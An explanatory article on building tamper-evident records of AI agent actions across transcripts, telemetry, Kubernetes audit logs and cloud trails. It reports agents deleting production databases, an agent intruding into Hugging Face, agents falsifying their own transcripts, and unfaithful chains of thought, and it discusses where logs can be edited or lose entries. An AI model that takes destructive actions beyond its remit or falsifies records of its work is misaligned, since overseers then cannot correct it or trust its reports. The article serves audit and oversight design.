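# Tamper-evident records of what AI agents did: transcripts, Kubernetes audit logs and cloud trails

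## What a record of an agent's actions has to prove

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command-line shell, a browser or a cloud provider's interface. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that decide and act with "limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it the instructions, runs the commands it requests and returns the results. Each such request is a tool call. A run is one complete execution of the agent, from the first instruction to the last output. The harness usually also writes the transcript, which is the ordered record of instructions, model output,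 tool calls and results.

An agent that works on a company's computers also leaves traces outside the transcript. Many companies run their software on a cluster, a group of machines managed as a single pool. Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing clusters, can log requests to the cluster's central interface. The company may also rent databases and storage through a cloud account, and the cloud provider logs calls to that account in a cloud trail. Both logs typically record the agent under a service account, which is an identity for software rather than a person.

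In a hypothetical case, an online shop's payment service keeps crashing, and an engineer asks an agent to repair it. The agent reads the error messages, restarts the service in the cluster, sees it crash again and concludes that a leftover test database is to blame. It asks the harness to delete that database through the cloud account, but the command contains the name of the live database, which holds the customers' orders.

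Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider in April 2026. The agent had run into a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, and used an access token with broad permissions, according to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*. Both stories rest largely on the customer's account, and in both the agent later produced a text admitting fault. Such a text may be accurate, but the model generates it after the damage, and an investigator needs records made at the time.

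### The investigator's questions

Someone at the shop now has to establish five things:

- **What did the agent do?** The answer needs the exact command, including the name of the database.
- **Which run did it?** The shop may have twenty agents at work under one service account.
- **Under whose authority?** The engineer asked for a repair. Whether that request, a standing permission or a separate approval covered a deletion is another matter.
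- **On what information?** The agent had read error messages and a list of databases, and perhaps an outdated page of documentation.
- **With what effect?** The command may have failed, or succeeded and left the backups intact.

Conventional security logs cover some of this. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, calls for audit records that establish the type of event, its time and place, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. These items cover the action and its effect fairly well. For authority, the catalogue only suggests, as an optional addition, logging the access rules that a system applied. The required items don't include what the actor had read beforehand. This omission matters more for agents than for human employees, whom an investigator can at least question, because the material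 an agent read two minutes earlier may fully explain what it did.

To fill these gaps, an article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a separate policy layer, rather than the model's own reasoning, make and record each decision to allow an action. It also recommends recording where the agent's inputs came from and when the agent retrieved them. The article draws on several agent incidents, including the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

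Gaps like these can leave an inquiry without an answer, however long the log is. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditable Agents* that nobody can tell from a log whether an agent followed a rule if the rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry. For example, if the shop requires prior approval for deleting a live database but its logs don't record approvals, they can't establish whether the agent broke the rule. Logs can also lack context. An entry for a successful deletion looks the same whether the agent tried once or tried again after a safeguard had refused it.

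### Four properties behind the word "immutable"

To serve as evidence, a record needs four separate properties, and in the shop's case each can fail while the other three hold. Immutability, which vendors and security writers often promise or demand, concerns only what happens to an entry after it is written. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, says that detailed, immutable records make accountability possible.

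| Property | Meaning | How it fails alone |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The entries still read as they did when first written. | A week later, somebody edits the deletion entry so that it names the test database. |
| Completeness | Every action that belonged in the log has an entry, and the entry is still there. | The log holds accurate entries for the restarts and none for the deletion. |
| Authenticity of the writer | The entry comes from the party it gives as its writer. | The harness crashes before logging the deletion. An engineer adds the entry from memory, gets every detail right and files it under the harness's name. |
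| Truth when written | The entry matches what happened. | The harness logs the deletion of the test database, although the command it ran named the live one. |

The failure of authenticity matters even though the entry is correct. An investigator would take the entry for a record that a machine made at the time, when it is one person's recollection, and that person may have a stake in the outcome.

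Completeness is the hardest of the four to judge from the record alone. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and left both the reply and its refusal out of the saved record. For this or one other reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs in one set of experiments. The refused calls never ran, so leaving them out hid nothing the agent did, but the transcript has no visible gap where the model attempted them.

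### Preventing changes and revealing them

There are two ways to protect a finished entry. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting an object until a set period has passed. NIST defines write-once media strictly, including recordable discs but excluding USB drives with switchable write protection. The other way is a tamper-evident record, which allows changes but lets a later check detect them.

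Prevention and detection can each make up for the other's weakness. An altered log may look normal if prevention fails, and an investigator who detects the alteration may still have no copy of the original. The SEC, the US securities regulator, used to require broker-dealers to keep electronic records only in write-once form, but it now also accepts an audit trail. Under that alternative, the Journal of Accountancy explains, the system must make it possible to re-create an original record after somebody alters or overwrites it, which is a stricter requirement than tamper-evidence alone.

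Tamper-evidence usually starts from a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. With a sound modern procedure, nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the shop sends the hash of Monday's log to an outside auditor, the auditor can hash the log again on Friday and compare the two hashes to see whether it has changed. The auditor has to keep the first hash, because anyone who can edit both the log and the stored hash can make them match again. Hash chains and Merkle trees extend this idea from a single file to a log that keeps growing.

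A digital signature is a value computed from a secret key and the data, normally the data's hash. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but that key cannot be used to sign. A valid signature therefore shows that someone who held the secret key signed exactly this data, which supports both integrity and authenticity. This depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who steals a copy can also produce valid signatures.

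Nian and colleagues grade protection on a scale from none, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. Even the top grade doesn't ensure that a record is complete or true, as Dai and colleagues demonstrated. They added a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, to the record kept by a harness called aider, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false records after the harness wrote them.

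### Who might alter a record, and who should keep it

An agent can alter anything its permissions allow it to. If the harness saves the transcript on the disk where the agent runs its commands, the agent may well be able to change it. It could do so without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting old log files when told to free disk space.

An intruder who has stolen the agent's credentials can tamper with the same records as the agent and has more reason to do so. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends tamper-resistant logging because an attacker who compromises an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. Any surviving records may also be misleading, since the cluster and the cloud account log the intruder's actions under the agent's service account.

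The operator, the company that runs the agent, often controls the harness, the cluster and the cloud account. If customers claim compensation for lost orders, the shop has an interest in what the transcript shows. NIST describes a smaller version of this conflict. It warns that privileged users who are being audited may inhibit the audit or modify its records, and it advises letting only a limited group of privileged users control logging.

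A storage administrator can destroy a log without touching the agent, even by accident. NIST offers dual authorisation to guard against deliberate deletion, requiring two people to approve the removal of audit data. It also recommends keeping records on a physically separate system, so that a break-in on the audited machine does not affect them.

The common remedy is that the party being recorded should not control the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof of why this matters for completeness. Suppose an operator claims that a person approved every deletion, and the only log is the operator's own, in which every entry shows an approval. A second history is identical except for one more deletion, which nobody approved and the operator left out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, but the claim is true only in the first. A method that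 reads only this log can't distinguish the two histories, so it can't soundly confirm the claim. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature is valid in both.

Disproving the claim is easier, because one unapproved deletion in a cloud trail refutes it, provided that the separate record of approvals is complete. An unexplained entry in a second log does not refute it by itself. In a case that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, an agent's signed log lists three emails and the company's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

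Agent software rarely follows the principle. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the harness wrote the record. Careful reading did not make up for the lack of an independent account. When the researchers altered one place in each of 115 records, the best AI reader overall flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the untouched ones. A human panel caught 37% of the altered copies.

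The researchers then kept a ledger outside the harness that logged the traffic between harness and model, the processes that started and the files that changed. They compared this ledger mechanically with the harness's records, under rules fixed beforehand, and found 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were short and ran in the researchers' own sandbox, and the ledger could not show everything. For example, if a final tool output never went back to the model, the ledger held only its exit code. Even so, the gap between the two methods is too wide for inattentive readers to explain it.

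A separate ledger also shifts the need for trust to whoever runs it. In this experiment, the researchers could check their ledger against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched. NIST's consultation does not settle whom to trust. Booth and colleagues ask how to ensure that agents log their actions in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", wording that still leaves the logging to the agent.

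### What accountability adds to a log

A log can have all four properties without anyone being answerable for what it shows. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this view, publishing information is not enough, because no particular body has to examine it. The consequences can be informal, such as damage to a reputation, but if none are possible, the actor is only volunteering information.

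Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test to AI and concludes that too many current systems fail it. Work on agent logging tends to define accountability more narrowly. For Nian and colleagues, it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A good record can make that possible, but the consequences have to come from an institution.

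In the shop's case, the agent is a poor candidate for the actor because, although it can generate an explanation, it has no money or job to lose. The possible actors are the engineer who gave the instruction, the manager who granted the permissions, the shop itself, and the companies that supplied the harness and the model. The records help divide responsibility among them. If the transcript shows that the cloud interface had labelled the live database as a test copy, suspicion shifts from the model to whoever applied the label.

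The forum also needs access to the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as requiring that "authorised parties" can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions, but leaves open who authorises them. If only the shop's managers can read the logs, they can discipline an engineer or change a supplier, but the customers who lost their orders can't check the shop's account of what happened. Punishment is only one use of such an inquiry. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) puts learning and better future behaviour ahead of blame, which for the shop might mean removing the agent's permission to delete live databases.

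## The agent transcript: what it holds and who writes it

A model usually retains nothing from one call to the next, so at every step of a run the harness sends it a context that includes the standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and earlier messages and results. The model's reply may contain a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. The reply may also contain a tool call with arguments, such as the name of the database to delete. The harness adds the result of the tool call to the context and starts the next step.

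A transcript can capture all of this. An invented entry for the step at which the online shop lost its orders might read:

```
run:               repair-payments-0412
step:              14
time:              2026-09-14 14:32:07 UTC
model requested:   example-model
model that replied: example-model-2026-08-01
context:           instructions, request, steps 1-13 (full text stored)
input tokens:      18,240
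chain of thought:  "Restarting did not help. The leftover test database
                   is blocking payments, so I will delete it."
tool call:         delete_database (call 0031)
arguments:         name = orders-live
result:            "Deletion started"
output tokens:     58
```

The entry records both the reasoning, which mentions a test database, and the argument, which names the live one. It also shows that the harness requested a model by its general name and that a particular version replied. An investigator would need to know that version to repeat the step. If the provider counted 18,240 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) but the stored context comes to only 9,000, part of the context is probably missing.

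### Four places to capture a step

Logging software can run inside the agent's container, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run, and observe which processes start and which files change. But the agent can then access the record, and agents in an OpenAI evaluation did falsify their transcripts.

A harness outside the container can keep the transcript where the agent's commands can't reach it. Because the harness handles both the model's requests and the tools' results, it can usually write the fullest record. The company operating the harness can still edit that record. A fault in the harness can also make the record wrong from the start, as when SWE-agent left out the replies it had refused. Proposed formats for agent records sign entries, but signing wouldn't correct such a fault.

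Some companies route all their model requests through a gateway, a server between the harness and the model. The gateway can store each context and reply independently of the harness. It doesn't observe the tools running, and it receives a tool's result only when the harness sends it to the model in the next request. If a separate team runs the gateway, it is harder for a single employee to alter both records, but the company still controls both.

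The model provider receives the same traffic and stores any copy it keeps on its own systems. The operator can't rewrite that copy, so Dai and colleagues could use one to check their ledger. But some services let the operator delete it, and the provider may have a stake in an inquiry if its model is under suspicion.

### What standard telemetry records by default

Harnesses often store the same information under different names, which makes their records hard to compare. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software behaves, is developing common names for the information AI systems record. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation with named attributes. A trace links the spans of one job. Step 14 would produce a span for the model call and another for the tool call.

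OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the version that predates its move to a new repository, requires only two attributes for every model call, the type of operation and the provider's name. The name is the recording software's best guess, because several companies offer models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. The conventions also require the requested model and the conversation's identifier when they are available. They recommend adding the model that replied, the token counts, the tool's name and the identifier of the tool call. Instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results are optional, and logging software should leave them out unless the user opts in.

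With these defaults, the shop would know that a tool called delete_database ran at 14:32 and returned no error. It wouldn't know which database the agent named, because the database name is an argument and the defaults don't record arguments.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development" and had made no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry tells existing logging software to keep using the older names unless the user chooses the new ones, so anyone combining logs must check which version each log follows.

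Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export OpenTelemetry traces, but tracing is off by default. Even with tracing on, it redacts user prompts, the details of tool inputs and tool content until someone changes three more settings. It then records shell command output up to a default limit of 60 KB and marks any truncation with the original length. If a call ends in an error, Claude Code writes no output event, though the trace still marks the execution as failed. A separate span covers the wait for a permission decision, which helps show on what authority the agent acted.

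The harness sends traces in batches, every five seconds by default, and Anthropic warns that any traces not yet sent are lost if the process crashes. Administrators can lock the address of the receiving server so that developers can't redirect the data. Developers could still switch an export off, so Anthropic advises administrators who need certainty to lock that setting as well.

### AgentTrace and its three surfaces

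AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a scheme that gives the model's reasoning its own kind of record. Their Python package sorts events into three groups, which they call surfaces:

| Surface | What the package records | Step 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Calls to the agent program's own methods, with start, completion or error, duration, and summaries of arguments and results | The deletion method starts and completes |
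| Cognitive | Prompts, replies, plans and any reasoning that the reply marks off from the answer | The sentence about a leftover test database |
| Contextual | Contact with outside systems such as databases, web interfaces and file systems | The request to the cloud account |

Every record has its own identifier, its surface (operational, cognitive or contextual), a precise timestamp, and trace and span identifiers. Investigators can use the shared trace identifier to compare what the model wrote with what the program did. The package writes operational and cognitive records to local files and sends contextual records mainly as OpenTelemetry spans.

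These records have several weaknesses as evidence. A summary of the arguments may omit the one that matters. The package's wrappers run in the agent program's own process, so whoever controls that process can influence what they write. The package only appends to the files, but the design includes no hashes or signatures that would reveal a later edit. AlSayyad and colleagues also decided that a logging failure should never stop the agent, so a payment repair can continue when the log server is down, but some actions may leave no entry. Their paper describes the design and reports no experiments, so its claim of minimal overhead and the completeness of its records remain untested.

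### What the transcript can prove about reasons

A cloud trail may show that a service account deleted the live database. To find out why, the shop needs the transcript, which contains the engineer's request, the error messages and database list that the agent read, and the reasons the model gave. If the agent read an outdated page that described orders-live as a spare copy, the transcript will include that page.

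The transcript records only the effects that are reported back to the harness. When the cloud interface replies "Deletion started", that reply doesn't show whether the deletion finished, whether the backups survived, or what a script that the agent left running did an hour later.

An agent's stated reasons need a different kind of caution. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that led to the model's answer. In a common test, they plant a hint in a question, look for cases where the model's answer relies on it, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length acknowledged using such hints less than 20% of the time.

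*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the faithfulness of a model's reasoning varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the comparison used one standard test and only hints that invite the model to agree with the user. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, because reasoning can look faithful and still omit a key factor. An investigator who finds no false statement in a chain of thought may therefore still miss the main cause of the agent's action.

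The difficulty of a task also seems to affect how faithful the written reasoning is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. An agent probably needs several steps of reasoning to diagnose a crashing payment service, but very little to decide to delete a database it has already identified as the cause. The sentence just before the deletion may therefore be less reliable than the diagnosis. This extrapolates from tests with planted hints in exam-style questions, which may reveal little about agents that work for hours.

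The model's sentence about a leftover test database is therefore evidence, but not proof, that it confused two names. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a test from research on faithfulness: change the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. On a copy of its systems, the shop could remove the error that the agent blamed on the database and rerun step 14 many times, since a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent still deleted the database about as often, the error was probably not the reason. This test needs the full context and the same model version, so a shop that kept only the default telemetry couldn't run it.

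### How long the provider keeps its copy

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Its Responses API, a common interface for building agents, also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion of API data within 30 days, with exceptions, while its *API and data retention* describes conversation content as "not retained by default", apart from certain models. These two statements create different expectations, so customers who plan to rely on the provider's copy should check their contract.

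OpenAI's interfaces for agents and conversations store whole sessions until the customer deletes them, as does Anthropic's Managed Agents service. Anthropic's Compliance API, which organisations use for oversight, can also capture transcripts of local sessions in products such as Claude Code, and Anthropic stores these for six years by default.

Both companies offer zero-retention contracts to approved customers. Anthropic then stores no prompts or responses after it has returned the reply, and OpenAI excludes customer content from its abuse logs and disables the storage of responses. Neither arrangement covers everything:

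| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Services outside the contract | Agent and conversation interfaces, among others, may still store content | Managed Agents sessions remain until the customer deletes them |
| Content that safety systems flag | For customers moved to "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep and review it | Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years |
| Changes for particular models | OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from specific customers after written notice | The most capable models require 30 days' retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception |

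Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated systems that look for misuse, even when it stores no conversation. The 30-day retention rule for its most capable models took effect on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of variations of one prompt. Anthropic says it logs every human access to the retained conversations, and that its reviewers cannot suppress or modify the log.

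These periods serve the providers' needs more than their customers' investigations. If the shop first doubts its transcript six weeks after the deletion, the provider's copy of an ordinary call may well be gone. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider may never have stored a copy, so the shop would have no record outside its control to compare with its own.

### Secrets in the transcript

Zero retention exists because prompts and results can contain sensitive data. By step 14, the shop's agent may have read an access token in a configuration file and customers' addresses in a query result. A complete transcript copies both into a log, where every engineer who debugs the harness might see them. Leaving all content out of the log avoids this leak but also removes the database's name.

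OpenTelemetry considers full content on spans best suited to settings such as testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends a middle course of storing the content separately and putting only a reference on the span. The shop's engineers could then read timings and errors, while the content stayed behind stricter access controls. Some products already let customers capture the full content themselves. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes sending prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs from its Microsoft Office add-ins to a server that the customer runs, with the customer's own retention and encryption.

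Redaction software can also replace an access token with a marker that gives its type and a keyed hash, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. An investigator can then see that the agent used the same token at steps 3 and 14 without learning the token itself. An ordinary hash would not protect a phone number, because anyone could hash all possible numbers and look for the match.

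If the shop hashes an entry and later blanks out a customer's address, the hash no longer matches, and the redaction looks like tampering. Removing the address before hashing avoids this, but the original is then lost. Alternatively, the entry can contain only a keyed hash of content stored elsewhere. The shop can then delete the content when its retention period ends, and the entry will still verify, although nobody can reconstruct what the agent read.

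Wang advises that, before turning on content capture, companies decide where to allow it, what to filter, how long to keep the data and who may retrieve it. A sensible filter for the shop would remove tokens and customers' details but keep tool names, database names and approvals. The fields it keeps seldom contain secrets, and an investigation of the deletion would be hard to start without them.

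## The Kubernetes audit log

Unlike the transcript, which comes from the harness, a Kubernetes audit log comes from the cluster's API server. Kubernetes runs programs in containers, groups the containers into units called pods, and spreads the pods over the cluster's machines, called nodes. Engineers rarely start pods one by one. They describe the result they want in an object such as a deployment, which might specify three copies of the payment service, and Kubernetes starts and removes pods until the cluster matches the description. The API server is the central program that controls access to the database where these objects are stored. People, agents and Kubernetes' own components all send it requests to read or change objects, so its log can cover nearly every change to the cluster. The main exception is work that someone does directly on a node after logging in to it.

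*Auditing*, the official Kubernetes guide to this log, lists the questions the log should let an administrator answer, including what happened, when, to which object, who initiated it and from where. The list does not include why somebody made the request.

### From request to log entry

Suppose that at step 11, before it turns to the database, the shop's agent deletes the payment service's deployment to create a fresh one. The request carries a token for the agent's service account. The API server first authenticates the request by checking the token to identify the account. It then authorises the request by checking whether the cluster's access rules let this account delete deployments in this namespace, a named division of the cluster. Finally, admission rules can refuse or modify a request that the account is otherwise entitled to make, for example by protecting any deployment labelled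 as live. If the request passes, the API server removes the deployment from its database and replies.

The API server can write an audit event at several stages of a request. It writes RequestReceived as soon as the auditing code receives the request, which is after authentication but before the other two checks. It writes ResponseComplete once it has sent its full reply. ResponseStarted falls between them and applies only to long-running requests, such as a watch, where the client stays connected to receive changes as they occur. Panic marks an internal server error that kept the request from completing, as Google Cloud's *Audit policy* explains. An ordinary deletion therefore produces two events, RequestReceived and ResponseComplete.

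Refused requests produce events too. If the access rules blocked the agent's first attempt and somebody then widened its permissions, the log could show both attempts, and an investigator would know that a safeguard had initially blocked the agent.

### How much each entry holds

An audit policy, a file that the administrator writes, sets one of four levels for each kind of request. The levels differ most visibly when a request changes part of an object:

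| Level | What the API server stores | Entry if the agent cuts the payment service from three copies to none |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No entry |
| Metadata | The account, time, object, type of action and outcome | The agent's account changed the deployment "payments" |
| Request | The metadata and the content that the client sent | The new number of copies is zero |
| RequestResponse | All of the above and the content that the API server returned | The whole deployment as it stood after the change |

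These entries may not include the old number of copies, in which case an investigator would have to find it in an earlier entry or a backup. The content logged at the Request level can also differ from what the cluster stored, because the API server logs it before admission rules can modify it.

A short policy for the shop might look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages:
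  - "RequestReceived"
rules:
  - level: None
    users: ["system:kube-proxy"]
    verbs: ["watch"]
    resources:
      - group: ""
        resources: ["endpoints", "services"]
  - level: RequestResponse
    verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
    resources:
      - group: "apps"
        resources: ["deployments"]
  - level: Metadata
```

The first rule discards routine traffic from a networking component. The second stores changes to deployments in full, and the last stores the metadata of everything else. The API server applies the first rule that matches, so if the Metadata rule were at the top, it would match every request and the rule on deployments would never take effect. A request that matches no rule gets the level None, and without a policy file the API server logs nothing.

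The Metadata rule also covers secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and tokens, so the log records that an agent read a secret but not what the secret contained. The example policy in the official guide does the same. Deployment settings can also contain passwords, so full log entries about deployments need the same protection as a transcript.

### Reading the entry for a deletion

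The real log stores each event as a line of JSON, a common text format for structured data. Set out for reading and slightly shortened, the event for step 11 might be:

```
level:             RequestResponse
auditID:           5f0c2a7e-3b1d-4e6a-9c58-0d7b41e2f9aa
stage:             ResponseComplete
received:          2026-09-14 14:21:40.118204 UTC
verb:              delete
objectRef:         deployment "payments" in namespace "shop"
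user:              system:serviceaccount:agents:repair-agent
impersonatedUser:  mira@shop.example
sourceIPs:         10.0.4.17
userAgent:         kubectl/v1.36.0 (linux/amd64)
responseStatus:    Success (code 200)
annotations:       authorisation decision: allow
                   reason: role "deployer", granted to mira@shop.example
```

- **auditID** identifies the request. If the policy keeps several stages, all their events share this value.
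- **verb** and **objectRef** give the action and its target. Together they answer the question of what the agent did to the cluster.
- **user** is the identity that the API server authenticated, here the service account "repair-agent" in the namespace "agents".
- **impersonatedUser** appears only if the caller asked to act as somebody else.
- **sourceIPs** lists network addresses. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, the reference for these fields, warns that the client can set every address except the last.
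- **userAgent** is the client program's description of itself. Here it gives kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes. The reference says that nobody should trust this field, because the client supplies it.
- **responseStatus** gives the outcome. A code of 403 would mean that the API server had refused the request.

The annotations also record the access rule that allowed the action, a detail that NIST's catalogue treats as optional. They don't show that Mira asked for the deletion, because the API server can check only that repair-agent may act in her name and that she may delete deployments.

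Recording both the agent and the person it works for is still worthwhile. In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax recommends that an agent working for one person keep its own identity and attach that person's identity to each request. The logs then show both names, and the agent can do only what both are permitted to do. Kubernetes' ordinary impersonation records both names but doesn't limit the agent to the permissions they share. It checks the deletion itself against Mira's permissions alone, so an agent that impersonates an administrator gets the administrator's permissions.

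A code of 200 means that the API server accepted the deletion request. Other Kubernetes components then remove the deployment's pods under their own accounts, so these removals appear in separate log entries. An investigator who filters the log for repair-agent would miss those entries and could underestimate the damage. The deletion event also usually lacks the deleted configuration, even at the fullest logging level, because the API server normally replies with just a confirmation. To rebuild the deployment, the shop would need to get the configuration from its original files, a backup or an earlier event.

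### Activity outside the API server

The command that deleted the live database, and the shop's orders with it, would not appear in this log because the agent sent it to the cloud provider, not through the API server. This is true even if the shop has linked the agent's service account to a role in the cloud account.

The audit log also omits most work done inside a container. Users can run commands in a running container through a Kubernetes operation called exec. *Auditing user activity in pods and nodes with the Security Profiles Operator* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes an engineer who opens an exec session to investigate a bug and accidentally deletes a configuration file. The audit log records that the engineer opened the session, but not what they typed.

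This limit applies less strictly to a command that the client supplies when it opens the session. Elastic's *How to correlate Kubernetes audit logs with container runtime data* shows that the requestURI field, which contains the address of the request, then includes the whole command. Many agents send one complete command per tool call, while a person might open a shell and type for an hour, so the audit log can hold more of an agent's exec activity than of a person's. If the command only starts a script, though, the entry includes the script's name but not its contents.

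Records from the nodes can fill much of this gap. The Security Profiles Operator, an add-on for Kubernetes, logs the programs that start inside containers, with their arguments, start times and user IDs. By default, nothing in an exec session identifies who opened it, so the add-on puts the ID of the original API request in the session's environment and copies it into its own log entries. An investigator can then match each program to the request that opened the session, and so to an account. The add-on mainly logs new processes, so investigators need another record of the changes that a running program makes to files.

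CNCF calls the log "unalterable", but that depends on where the entries are stored. The add-on can store them on the node itself, where a node administrator could presumably edit them.

Elastic sells a similar monitor, which records both processes and file changes. Its entries share no request identifier with the audit log, so an investigator matches the two by namespace, pod name and time, often within a window of 15 to 60 minutes. This is weaker evidence, because if two service accounts opened sessions in the same pod during that window, the investigator can tell what ran there but not which account started it.

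### One account, many runs

The user field names a credential, so if several agents share repair-agent, the log alone may not show which run deleted the deployment.

When an agent runs in a pod and uses the token that Kubernetes issued to that pod, the audit event often includes the pod's name as well as the service account's. Elastic found other calls that the log attributed only to a service account. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* recommends running agents as Jobs, which are Kubernetes objects for tasks that finish, and giving them short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. If every run has its own Job and the harness records the pod's name in the transcript, a pod name in the audit log identifies a single run.

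Giving each agent its own service account is simpler, but it doesn't distinguish between runs of the same agent. It can also fail when requests go through a proxy that adds the credential, which some companies use to keep credentials away from agents. Thakker points out that if the proxy uses one shared credential, every agent looks identical in the logs.

### Files, buffers and lost events

The API server can deliver events in two ways. The log backend writes them to a file on the machine where the API server runs. The webhook backend sends them over the network to another system. Both have settings that control what happens when logging can't keep up.

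With the log backend, the API server by default processes each event before it replies. The administrator can limit the age, size and number of log files, so routine clean-up may delete old entries. If the API server runs in a pod, the administrator must also connect the log to persistent storage, or the log may be lost with the pod.

For speed, the webhook backend collects events in a buffer and sends them in batches, waiting at most 30 seconds to fill each one. By default, the buffer holds 10,000 events, a batch holds up to 400, and the API server sends an average of at most ten batches a second. That allows about 4,000 events a second, or 2,000 requests if each produces two events. If events arrive faster than that for long enough, the buffer overflows and the API server drops some of them. Few organisations would reach that rate, but events waiting in the buffer can also be lost if the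 API server crashes.

A stricter setting, blocking-strict, makes the whole request fail if the API server can't log it at the RequestReceived stage. The shop's policy omits that stage to save space, so the shop would have to restore it to benefit from the setting. With blocking-strict, a logging failure could keep the shop from repairing its payment service. AgentTrace, by contrast, is designed so that a logging failure never stops an agent.

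Kubernetes also counts the events it exports and those it drops because of an export error. The second count gives an investigator some evidence of whether the log is complete, which most logs don't offer, but it doesn't identify the missing events.

### When the agent has administrator rights

An agent with administrator rights in the cluster may be able to edit a log file stored on the cluster's own machines. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 became an administrator of several internal clusters, according to *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media.

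With a managed cluster, a cloud company runs the API server and can send the audit log to a system outside the cluster, though the customer may have to set this up. OVHcloud's *Enhancing Kubernetes Security* describes how the company's customers create a data stream on its log platform and then subscribe their cluster to it. Administrator rights inside the cluster are then not enough to rewrite entries that have already left it. Someone with sufficient rights in the cloud account might still delete them, so the organization should give those rights to people who don't administer the cluster.

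Permissions at the destination matter too. Google's k8s-aibom lists the AI software running in a cluster. According to a Japanese news report, @IT's *Google、Kubernetesで動く“野良AI”を棚卸しするOSS「k8s-aibom」公開* (2026), the tool sends its lists to outside storage under an account that can create new files but can't overwrite old ones. A hijacked node or a privileged insider can't use that account to revise earlier lists. The tool doesn't handle audit logs, but an audit log exporter could use the same restriction.

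### The Kubo team's missing details

Good storage can't restore details that the audit policy left out. The team behind Kubo, a product of the software company Hexabase, described such a case in *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (November 2026). The team had begun running an AI agent in a pod on K3s, a lightweight version of Kubernetes. The team noticed signs that the agent had done something to the cluster and wanted to know whether a setting had changed by mistake. The audit log showed little more than that a certain service account had called the API server at a certain time.

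The team traced the problem to two decisions. Its audit policy recorded requests at roughly the Metadata level, so an entry could show that an agent had updated a pod but not which setting it had changed. The team had also run several agent tasks under one service account or a reused token, so they all appeared in the log under the same name.

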